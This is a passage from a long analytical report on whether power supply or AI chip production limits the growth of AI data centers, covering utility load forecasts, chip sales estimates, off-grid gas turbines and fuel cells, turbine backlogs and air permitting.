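At the central estimates, a company would have about five times as many chips as it could power. But the ranges overlap widely. If chip supply were at the bottom of its range and power in the middle, both would limit growth at the same time. Epoch AI added that power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and suppliers should be able to add 100 GW if they plan three to five years ahead. New chip factories need huge investments and very specialized workers.

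### From one training run to a year's gigawatts

Epoch AI studied the largest single training run, not how many gigawatts the whole industry can add in a year, and several of its limits matter only for a single run. A 5 GW ceiling on one campus doesn't stop companies from building twenty 500 MW campuses. Limits on data, run length and the links between sites don't apply to the many servers that answer users' questions.

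The growth rates for power and chips carry over, and power remains the lower limit. Epoch AI applied roughly the same 26 percent share to both, so removing it leaves 30 GW of power and enough chips to use about 160 GW. However, the power figure covers only the United States, while the chip figure covers the world. If the United States has 70 percent of AI data centers, as Dylan Patel estimates, 30 GW there corresponds to about 43 GW worldwide, and the chips could still use almost four times that much.

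American AI data centers had about 3 GW of facility power at the end of 2023. Reaching 30 GW by the end of 2029 requires growth of 47 percent a year. At that rate, the country would add about 1.4 GW in 2024, 3 GW in 2026 and nearly 10 GW in 2029.

### How the assumptions have held

The central estimate for power was far too low. It implied 9 to 10 GW of American AI capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's site data imply 33 GW of servers worldwide, or about 43 GW with cooling and losses. A 70 percent share of that puts the United States at 30 GW in 2026, roughly what the central estimate allowed for 2030. The uncertainty is large, about 17 to 45 GW, but even the low end is well above 10 GW.

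Most of the error came from the 15 percent growth rate. Epoch AI took it from forecasts by utilities, Goldman Sachs and a power-industry research institute, which predicted data centers' expected growth rather than their maximum possible growth. Epoch AI acknowledged that the rate was "arguably conservative", and it also had developers' plans for 2024 and 2025, which implied 32 percent a year. At 25 percent, the rate SemiAnalysis forecast for the world, the same subtraction leaves about 31 GW for AI at the end of 2026, close to the actual amount.

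Some obstacles also mattered less than Epoch AI feared. Carbon pledges have not stopped developers from using gas, and companies that could not wait for the grid built their own plants. However, gas plants became more expensive to build. Epoch AI estimated that a plant without carbon capture would cost about $900 per kilowatt, and Patel's figure in 2026 was $1,500. Epoch AI's power range for a single campus still looks right, with the largest known site now just over 1 GW of IT power.

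The forecast growth rate for chips has held up. If the number of chips made grows 30 to 100 percent a year and each year's chips are 44 percent faster than the last, the computing power added each year grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's later sales data show growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Packaging grew slightly faster than TSMC's plans implied.

The assumption about wafers did not hold, and by 2026 TSMC's 3-nanometer lines were short of capacity, partly because newer chips use more silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, have twice the H100's die area, according to TechPowerUp, so a count of chips understates the wafers needed. Epoch AI had noted this. It had also noted that GPUs might come to dominate TSMC's most advanced lines, but left that possibility out of its main projection.

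The two limits came in the forecast order in 2025, at least at Microsoft. Early that year, Hood expected capacity to be roughly in line with demand by the end of June, according to CFO Dive. Later that year, Nadella said the company had GPUs in inventory that it could not install for lack of powered sites, as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports. The order for 2026 is in dispute. Power capacity has grown to about three times the level in Epoch AI's central path, while chip output has stayed within Epoch's range, so the fivefold gap between them has become much smaller.

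## 2025: utility load forecasts checked against chip supply

Epoch AI's 2024 ceiling for power was too low partly because it relied on utilities' cautious forecasts. Those forecasts then rose so quickly that by mid-2025 critics doubted whether the world could make enough chips to use that much electricity. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) added up the forecasts that American grid planners file with federal regulators. In 2022 the planners expected summer peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. The five-year figure rose to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure.

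Planners calculate a future power shortage by subtracting expected supply from the load forecast, which is a projection of electricity demand. If the forecast is 10 GW too high, the calculated shortage is also 10 GW too high.

### From a request to a forecast

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility works out what new substations would cost and when it could deliver the power. The developer decides whether to sign a service agreement only after getting these estimates. According to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), several utilities make the customer pay for at least 50 to 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. Some agreements run for only a year, while utilities have proposed terms of up to 30 years.

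Power plants and lines take years to build, so utilities plan for some customers who have not yet signed contracts. Many multiply each early request by a probability, so that a 500 MW request with a 20 percent chance counts as 100 MW. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) points out that many of the planned facilities are of new types with no track record. Utilities therefore have little to base the probabilities on.

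PJM has no connection queue of its own for large customers. It asks its utilities for their load forecasts in July, evaluates them in the fall and publishes its own forecast in January, according to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025). For the near-term years PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a signed service agreement, and it discounts later projects that lack one. In December 2025 PJM's board wrote that this review had produced a significantly lower forecast than the utilities had submitted (PJM, 2025).

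PJM tightened its vetting of large load requests again for its 2027 forecast. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) reports that utilities had to ask customers whether they had filed the same request elsewhere. PJM also hired a consultant to study what could hold data centers back, including shortages of power and materials. E&E News' *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* reports that PJM wants more evidence on how fast developers can build while chips and electronics are short.

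### Why requests exceed what developers build

London Economics International estimates that a data center takes two to three years to design, permit and build. Clean-energy plants that opened in 2023 took a median of five years from grid request to operation. Because connecting to the grid takes longer than building a data center, developers apply to several utilities at once and choose the best offer. An early request costs very little. Sometimes several companies also pitch the same project, and a former energy strategy director at Meta said technology companies were receiving identical proposals more than once.

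A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times more requests than data centers under construction. In line with this, S&P Global (2025) reports that AEP, a utility operating in several states, had requests for 190 GW, about eight times the 24 GW that customers had committed to by 2030. Data centers accounted for 18 GW of those commitments. AEP bases its forecast on the commitments, so the excess requests don't imply that the forecast is eight times too high.

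Other projects are real plans by companies that may not be able to carry them out. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects, 87 GW in total, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). Projects can also disappear quickly. Georgia Power's expected load from large customers fell by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025, according to the consultancy E3 (2025).

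Utilities have limited reason to be strict in their load forecasts. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, and its other customers bear much of the cost if a new plant is underused. Microsoft, which builds data centers, asked Georgia's regulator to base approval of near-term plans mainly on projects with firm commitments.

Discounting requests can correct the national total and still leave every local forecast wrong. Suppose a developer needs one 500 MW site and asks five utilities for power. If each utility gives the project a 50 percent chance, their forecasts include a combined 1,250 MW for it. If each gives it a 20 percent chance, the total is correct, but four utilities each plan for 100 MW that never arrives and the fifth is 400 MW short.

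### The main American forecasts

PJM's January 2026 forecast was lower than its previous one through 2032 and higher after that. It cut the expected peak by about 4 GW for 2027 and 4.4 GW for 2028, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PJM's *Planning* gives an earlier projection that data centers would add up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* includes the forecast made by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid.

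Some forecasters start from projects or equipment instead of utility filings. The electricity research institute EPRI varies the share of planned projects it assumes developers will finish. In its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium case includes all projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works from equipment data, projected in December 2024 that American data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, an average of 37 to 66 GW. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updates that work.

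| Forecast | Projection |
|---|---|
| Planners' filings, added up by Wilson and colleagues, November 2025 | Peak demand up 166 GW from 2025 to 2030, 90 GW of it from data centers |
| PJM, January 2026 | Peak of about 222 GW in 2036, up 65.7 GW in ten years |
| ERCOT, from Ascend Analytics | Peak of 154 GW by 2035 |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Data centers use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent; medium case 13 percent |
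| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | 118 GW of data centers in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035 |
| S&P Global, cited by BloombergNEF in July 2026 | More than 180 GW of data centers in 2030 |

Wilson and colleagues thought the planners' 90 GW forecast was about 25 GW too high. One tracker listed around 60 GW of data centers due to open before 2029, and the bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments. But TD Cowen's projection dated from mid-2024, and later forecasts are both below and above 90 GW. BloombergNEF's implies growth of about 71 GW from the end of 2025, and S&P Global's about 116 GW.

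### London Economics International counts the chips

In July 2025 London Economics International, a consultancy working for an environmental group, calculated how many AI chips the United States would need if utility load forecasts came true, and compared that with how many the world could make.

It first added up data-center forecasts for regions with 77 percent of American generating capacity, using the low case wherever planners gave a range. Forecast demand in these regions rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW, or 9.5 GW a year.

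Next it estimated the power that each chip adds to a site, including its share of storage, networking and cooling. It assumed that 59 percent of the electricity goes to computing, the low end of a range from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and that cooling and losses add 20 percent. It also assumed that chips draw 3 percent more power each year as they become denser. The result was a little over 1,500 watts per chip in 2025 and over 1,750 in 2030. Starting from an H100's 700 watts reproduces these figures:

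700 ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 ≈ 1,420 watts in 2023, growing 3 percent a year

Dividing the yearly growth in demand by the power per chip gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year for the United States.

It estimated world supply by starting with the 3.85 million data-center GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19 percent in 2024, 11 percent in 2025, 10 percent a year through 2028 and 7.6 percent a year after that, which gives 7.9 million chips in 2030. These rates came from the high end of forecasts for the semiconductor industry.

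All the chips made from 2025 through 2030 would then need 63 GW, and meeting the American forecasts would take 90 percent of them. London Economics International called this unrealistic because the United States accounted for slightly less than half of world chip demand. With half the chips, the country could fill about 31 GW of new data centers, so some 25 GW of the forecast growth would not happen. If the US share were instead the 70 percent that Dylan Patel estimates for AI data centers, the excess would shrink to about 13 GW.

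### The same arithmetic with newer sales data

Chip output has grown much faster than London Economics International assumed. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. About 26 GW of that is for chips sold in 2024 and 2025. London Economics International's assumptions imply about 14 GW for those two years.

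Its starting point was, if anything, too high. At 1,420 watts each, 3.85 million chips would have needed 5.5 GW in 2023, twice what Epoch AI's sales table implies, probably because the count included many smaller GPUs. Its larger error was applying the whole semiconductor industry's growth rate to AI chips. AI processors used only about 2 percent of comparable wafers in 2023, so their output could grow many times faster than the industry's by taking wafers from phones and PCs.

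Epoch AI's totals imply that the power needed by each year's chips rose about 2.6-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, if the growth was steady. Chips sold in 2025 would then need roughly 19 GW. Using that as the new starting point gives:

| World chip supply | Power for chips sold in 2025 | Power for chips sold 2025–2030 | Share that 57 GW of US growth would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Economics International | 8 GW | 63 GW | 90 percent |
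| Newer sales data, no growth after 2025 | 19 GW | 114 GW | 50 percent |
| Newer sales data, London Economics International's growth rates after 2025 | 19 GW | 157 GW | 36 percent |

On these numbers, there are enough chips to meet the forecasts even if production never rises above its 2025 level. The 57 GW covers 77 percent of the country. Scaling it to the whole country gives 74 GW, or 65 percent of the chip supply if production does not grow. That is close to the 64 percent American share of the world's AI chips, measured by power, that BloombergNEF projects for 2033, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

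The planners' later forecast of 90 GW is harder to reconcile with chip supply. It covers growth after 2025, so the chips would have to be made from 2026 through 2030. If chip output did not grow, the chips made in those years would need 95 GW worldwide, and the United States would have to take nearly all of them. If output grew at London Economics International's rates, they would need 138 GW, and the American share would be 65 percent. The forecast is therefore plausible if chip output keeps growing by about 10 percent a year, far more slowly than in recent years.

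These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. It also puts a site's power draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and using that ratio instead of 2.5 would lower the new supply figures by a fifth. Some new chips will also replace old ones and need no new power. Neither adjustment restores the original result for the 57 GW, but together they could make the 90 GW forecast too high again if chip output grew slowly.

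BloombergNEF did a similar comparison in July 2026 and found the opposite of London Economics International's result. Expected chip sales between 2023 and 2033 would be enough for 325 GW of data centers worldwide, including 207 GW in the United States, if nothing else limited construction. The U.S. figure is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects developers to build there, given energy constraints. The gap is 42 GW in 2030, Utility Dive reports. BloombergNEF notes that the gap would narrow if companies bought fewer chips, sent more of them abroad or replaced old ones sooner.

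### Does an inflated forecast mean that chips bind?

If forecasts call for more data centers than the world's chips can fill, some of those data centers will never need power, and the forecasts overstate the power shortage. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of backstop generating capacity for data centers. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports an estimate by analysts at the bank Jefferies that PJM might need as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts. The difference, about 6 GW, is less than 4 percent of PJM's record peak of 165 GW, so a forecast error that is small relative to peak demand can account for most of a projected shortage.

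But a load forecast measures the power customers will want, not the power they can get, so it doesn't belong in the minimum rule. If forecasts call for 57 GW, the available chips could use 31 GW and the grid can supply 20 GW, then the forecasts are far too high, but power is still the limit. Finding the limiting input requires comparing chip supply with the power that will be available. BloombergNEF's comparison comes closer to this, because its forecast of what developers will build allows for energy constraints. Utility Dive also cites a Bank of America estimate that the United States could need over 230 GW of new generating capacity in five years, while regulated utilities will add about 93 GW.

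Forecasters can also answer that power is local. Georgia Power can't use a world total for chips to determine whether a particular customer will turn up, and a utility that wrongly dismisses a real project will be short of power whatever happens elsewhere. Texas may be facing a local shortage. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports Ascend Analytics' finding that over 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connection won't have matching generation by 2030. This is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because requests can far exceed commitments. At AEP, commitments came to only 13 percent of requests. If Texas is similar, generation for a fifth of the requests could be enough.

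The forecasts also include demand unrelated to AI chips. Of the 166 GW that Wilson and colleagues counted, manufacturing and other industry account for about 30 GW, oil, gas and mining for perhaps 10 GW, and homes, electric vehicles and other uses for about 30 GW. BloombergNEF expects AI to use only slightly more than half of American data-center capacity, but London Economics International treated all data-center growth as AI. If half of that growth were ordinary servers, meeting the forecasts would have taken 45 percent of the world's AI chips instead of 90, and the firm's objection would not have held even with its own figures for chip supply.

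Chip output can rise faster than expected, at least until it reaches limits such as the number of EUV tools. Data centers grew faster than some forecasters expected in 2025. BloombergNEF estimates that the United States ended the year with over 47 GW of data centers, 16 percent more than it had forecast. S&P Global counted 64.4 GW of grid power for data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, against a forecast of 58 GW. That total grew by about 13 GW in one year, more than the average of 9.5 GW a year that London Economics International had judged too high. But both forecasts came from market analysts, and one year of fast growth doesn't show that utilities' forecasts for 2030 are right.

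### Estimates that start from AI itself

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI's white paper *Scaling Intelligence* estimated AI's power demand from the computing that models need. It put U.S. AI power demand at 5 GW and projected more than 50 GW by 2030, over 5 percent of the country's generating capacity, as S&P Global reported. For single training runs, the two organizations extrapolated growth in training computation and cluster size, from which Epoch AI expected the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. That range includes Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 8 GW.

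The projection that all of American AI will need 50 GW by the end of 2030 now looks low. If 70 percent of the chips sold through 2025 went to the United States, they will need about 21 GW there once they are all running, and growth of only 19 percent a year would then bring the total to 50 GW by the end of 2030. Anthropic, also in 2025, estimated that the American AI industry would need 50 GW by 2028, which would take growth of 34 percent a year. Patel forecasts 20 GW of servers for 2026 alone, or 24 to 26 GW with cooling and losses, which would bring the total close to 50 GW two years before Anthropic's date.

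More efficient models reduce the demand for power only if companies buy fewer chips or leave some idle. If companies keep buying every chip that manufacturers can make, and run them all, efficiency increases the work AI does but leaves its electricity use about the same. Sceptics argue that AI may need much less power as models become more efficient, and London Economics International lists cheaper, less power-hungry models among the reasons developers might slow down. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025, but CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* found little sign that companies were cutting their investment plans in response. Industry leaders expected lower costs to create more uses for AI.

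## 2025: chips wait for power, and companies build their own plants

The most direct evidence that a lack of power held AI companies back in 2025 is chips that their owners could not switch on. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that hyperscalers could not power all the chips they owned, though it didn't say how many were idle. Its paper, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, argued that electricity was the binding constraint on American computing power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, new sites were waiting up to seven years for power.

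Microsoft's uninstalled GPUs are another example. Techzine reports that the host of the BG2 podcast asked Satya Nadella whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive that there would be no surplus of computing power for two or three years. According to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, Nadella replied that his biggest issue was power and that he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. His reply is strong evidence that Microsoft had more chips than it could use at the time, but weaker evidence of an electricity shortage, because he mentioned both power and buildings, and a late grid connection or a late building would leave chips idle.

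In Texas, the grid was clearly causing the delay. Developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, but barely more than one gigawatt had been approved in a year, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a December 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel. Yet every major AI cluster then running, except Musk's, used grid power. Sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured it in 2022 and 2023, before requests surged. The shortage therefore mostly hurt companies that wanted more power than they had reserved.

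### Energy, connections and machines

A data center can lack power because the region doesn't generate enough electricity, the grid can't connect the site in time, or nobody can sell the developer a generator. People call all three a power shortage, but each has a different remedy.

The United States has electricity to spare for most of the year, but much less when demand peaks. According to CSIS, the rated capacity of American power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. But the capacity planners can count on at peak has stagnated, because wind and solar replaced coal. PJM credits a coal plant with 84 percent of its rated output and a solar farm with 13 percent. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

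Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the real limit is connection to the grid. Before a grid operator connects a power plant or a large customer, it simulates the grid at peak demand to find out which lines the new connection would overload. The utility has to upgrade those lines. Operators take requests in order of arrival, including the many speculative ones, and developers have withdrawn 72 percent of all requests since 2000. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for disappear, and the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. It would also let new plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to switch off at peak hours, as Texas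 already allows.

Faster studies would help, but PJM's recent experience suggests they would not be enough. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 57 GW of planned power plants in PJM have cleared their studies. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements, largely because they could not get permits, equipment or financing. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–2028 still fell about 6.5 GW short. Nationally, the paper expects barely 15 GW a year of new capacity that counts at peak, compared with 21 GW of new data centers in 2026, and expects the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027. Works in Progress itself notes that the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. So connection was the first obstacle for many sites in 2025, but if it were removed, a shortage of power plants would soon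 be the next.

### How xAI powered its Memphis sites

Musk's AI company, xAI, was the first to get around the grid on a large scale. When its Colossus data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could draw only 8 MW from the grid, according to Works in Progress. That is about a twentieth of what 100,000 H100s need with cooling. xAI rented 16 MW gas turbines, which arrive on ordinary trucks and take a few weeks to set up, and added 34 truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid, a company that sells power as a service. The turbines at the site totaled 422 MW. xAI planned to use them until the utility finished its upgrades and then keep them as backup, an arrangement the industry calls bridge power.

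xAI repeated this at Colossus 2, which now belongs to SpaceX. It bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had about 200 MW of cooling in place by late August, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had needed 15 months for a similar amount of construction. The warehouse is a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and xAI put the power plant on the other side. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were temporary, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW, as Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) recount in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* The exemption for temporary turbines faces a challenge in federal court.

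Renting works only while someone has machines to rent. Companies that wanted to copy xAI on a larger scale had to order new ones.

### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar panels

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through blades that turn a generator. The largest turbines produce about 400 MW each. Utilities usually add a boiler and a steam turbine to use the heat in the exhaust. This arrangement, called combined cycle, is 50 to 80 percent more efficient than the gas turbine alone.

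Smaller machines are less efficient but faster to install. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate power on the ground, while industrial turbines are simpler and designed for use on land. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car engine. Fuel cells generate electricity by combining oxygen with hydrogen from the gas in a chemical reaction, without burning it. They also produce water and carbon dioxide, but almost no other air pollution.

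The table uses Patel's cost for combined cycle and Ontiveros and colleagues' delivery time for large turbines. The other cost and time figures come from Pandey and colleagues and date from December 2025.

| Type of plant | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines in combined cycle | About 400 MW | $1,500 | 3 to 4 years | About 2 years |
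| Aeroderivative turbines | 30 to 60 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | 5 to 50 MW | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months | Weeks |
| Reciprocating engines | 3 to 20 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months for larger ones |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000 to $4,000 | None given | Weeks |

Buyers have mostly taken whatever generating equipment they could get soonest. For Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio, the energy company Williams is building a plant with four models of turbine and engine, which will make maintenance harder.

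Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or air-pollution permit, but they take up a lot of room. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a campus that draws 1 GW around the clock needs at least 4 GW of them, plus batteries for every night and a reserve for cloudy weeks. A site without a grid connection also has trouble with short circuits, because circuit breakers trip in response to a surge of current. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics in solar and battery systems limit output to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. Holbrook and colleagues say this may be too little to trip a conventional breaker.

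### What expensive power adds to the cost of a chip

Simple arithmetic supports Patel's view that developers can afford up to $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts and runs for five years, or 43,800 hours, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to:

$2,000 × 1.4 ÷ 43,800 ≈ $0.06 an hour

The H100 costs about $1.40 an hour in total, so the more expensive plant adds less than 5 percent.

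This figure is too low for a site without a grid connection, because 1.4 kilowatts covers only the servers. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of servers, to allow for cooling and engines that are out of service. At that ratio, each H100 needs 2.3 kilowatts of generating capacity, and the extra cost is about 10 cents an hour. The calculation leaves out interest, which would raise the cost, and the value of the plant after five years, which would lower it.

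Small turbines and engines cost little more to build than a combined-cycle plant, but they burn more fuel, especially the turbines. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million BTU, a small turbine's extra fuel adds 2 to 4 cents an hour for each H100. Fuel cells are about as efficient as combined-cycle plants, so their extra cost is mostly construction.

Waiting costs much more. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 200 MW data center six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. An extra $2,000 per kilowatt for its power plant comes to about $660 million, with the same allowance for cooling and spares as in Shackelford County. Not all of the revenue is profit, but a company that has already bought the chips bears most of their cost whether or not they run.

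Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of servers and say that a company selling access to its models can earn this back in 20 days, assuming revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt and a gross margin of over 90 percent. Patel's estimate for Anthropic in March 2026 was much lower, at $60 billion of added revenue from about 4 GW, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Even at that rate, the plant would cost about four months of revenue. It would add about 13 percent to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of server capacity. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop a company from powering its chips, as long as demand for AI holds up. Delivery times and permits are more serious obstacles.

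### The queue for turbines

The wait for large gas turbines has grown. In March 2025, CSIS reported that manufacturers' order books stretched past 2028. By July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its 116 GW backlog equals almost five years of production at the 24 GW a year it has promised to reach. In November, ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) put the company's total order book, which includes other products, at $197 billion.

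| Manufacturer | Recent output | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, turbines | None given | 24 GW a year |
| Siemens Energy, turbines | About 20 GW a year | Over 30 GW a year by 2028 to 2030 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, turbines | None given | 30 percent more |
| Caterpillar, turbines | About 0.6 GW a year in 2020–2024 | 2.5 times 2024 output by 2030 |
| INNIO, engines | 3.5 GW a year in 2025 | About 10 GW a year by 2030 |
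| Bloom Energy, fuel cells | None given | 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 |

GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi could together make about 60 GW of turbines a year, according to a figure cited in Patel's interview. Patel expected the United States to add 20 GW of servers in 2026. Running them all on dedicated plants, with the same ratio of generating capacity to servers as in Shackelford County, would require 33 GW of generators, more than half of what the three companies could make in a year. Utilities worldwide want the same turbines.

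Turbine manufacturers have reasons to expand slowly. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, during the dot-com boom, but orders then collapsed, and its production fell below 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. Expansion is also difficult because turbine blades have to withstand extreme heat, and only four Western companies, which also supply jet engines, make them. The alloys contain metals such as yttrium, which China has placed under export controls.

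Engines need far less of these alloys, and utilities rarely buy engines, so data-center developers face less competition for them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. This supports Patel's view that developers can find other machines when turbines sell out.

The backlog also exaggerates the shortage somewhat. Some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without a site for them, hoping to resell their place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues describe one sale at 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent including all costs. Buyers probably wouldn't pay this much if early turbines were easy to find. Still, demand seems to be cooling. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes slower growth in orders, and in June Ontiveros and colleagues noted that more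 turbines were coming up for resale.

Generators are also useless without transformers and switchgear, which data centers need for their own electrical systems too.

### Air permits and pipelines

A gas plant's air permit depends on how much it would pollute if it ran at full output all year. In most areas, a plant without a steam turbine faces a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. Nitrogen oxides are often the problem. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a plant that emits 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour:

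0.10 grams × 250,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

A plant this clean therefore reaches the limit at about 259 MW, far less than a gigawatt campus needs. The review can add years. Limits are lower where the air is already polluted, and in Dallas and Houston the limit is 25 tons.

Project Jupiter, the Oracle data center in New Mexico, had trouble getting air permits for its own power plants. Its developer split the power supply into two plants and promised to keep each one's emissions just under the 250-ton threshold. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. The state's environment department found a limit so close to the threshold impractical to enforce, so the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to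 fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The state's supreme court halted the new permit proceedings in August.

Texas issues permits much faster. One developer there applied for a permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant on December 19, 2025, paid a $900 fee and received the permit on January 14. Permits this easy to get are weak evidence that a plant will be built, but they help explain why so many off-grid projects are in Texas.

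The United States has plenty of gas, but getting enough of it to a site is difficult. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for the power plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus is due to take 19 months from the federal application to first use. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but even before New Mexico's regulators blocked it, Holbrook and colleagues didn't expect gas until April or May 2027. Texas developers can often build their own lines with approval from a single state agency, but one landowner who refuses access can force them to change the route.

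Gas contracts also make it easier to judge which projects are real. The permit application for the Nexus Hubbard campus covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the contracted gas is enough for only about 750 MW.

### Keeping an off-grid plant running

The American grid has delivered power 99.93 percent of the time over the last ten years, which means about six hours of outages a year. A plant serving one data center needs spare machines to match that. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200 MW site, which could install 26 engines of 11 MW each, run 23 at about 80 percent of full load and keep three in reserve. If one fails, the others increase their output. The site would own 286 MW of engines, 43 percent more than it uses. Matching the grid's reliability is harder with large turbines, because losing one removes much more of the supply.

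AI servers are also hard to power because thousands of chips training one model start and stop their calculations together, so their power use swings. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, from SemiAnalysis, includes Google data showing swings of about 15 MW at an AI data center and 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center. On the grid, thousands of generators absorb such swings. At Colossus, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These jumps can wear out turbine shafts, and xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load.

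Fuel cells respond slowly, so they need supercapacitors, which store and release small amounts of energy very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW. Off-grid fuel cells on this scale are therefore still unproven.

Some AI companies have responded by accepting more downtime. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta aims for only 99 percent availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows up to 88 hours offline a year, and builds them without backup generators. Accepting more downtime makes off-grid power more practical for training, which can resume after an interruption. Customers who use a model for urgent work may tolerate less downtime.

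### Using the grid's idle hours

Data centers could also get more out of the existing grid. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data center that promises to cut its demand during those few hours can use the idle capacity without requiring new plants for the peak. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the country could accommodate 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their annual electricity, or about 22 hours a year at full load, according to Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*. The 76 GW is slightly more than the 71 GW of growth that BloombergNEF's forecast implies from the end of 2025 to 2030.

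Patel makes the larger claim that data centers could use another 20 percent of the American grid, or about 200 GW, if batteries and rarely used power plants covered the peaks. The data centers would not have to slow down during those peaks. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

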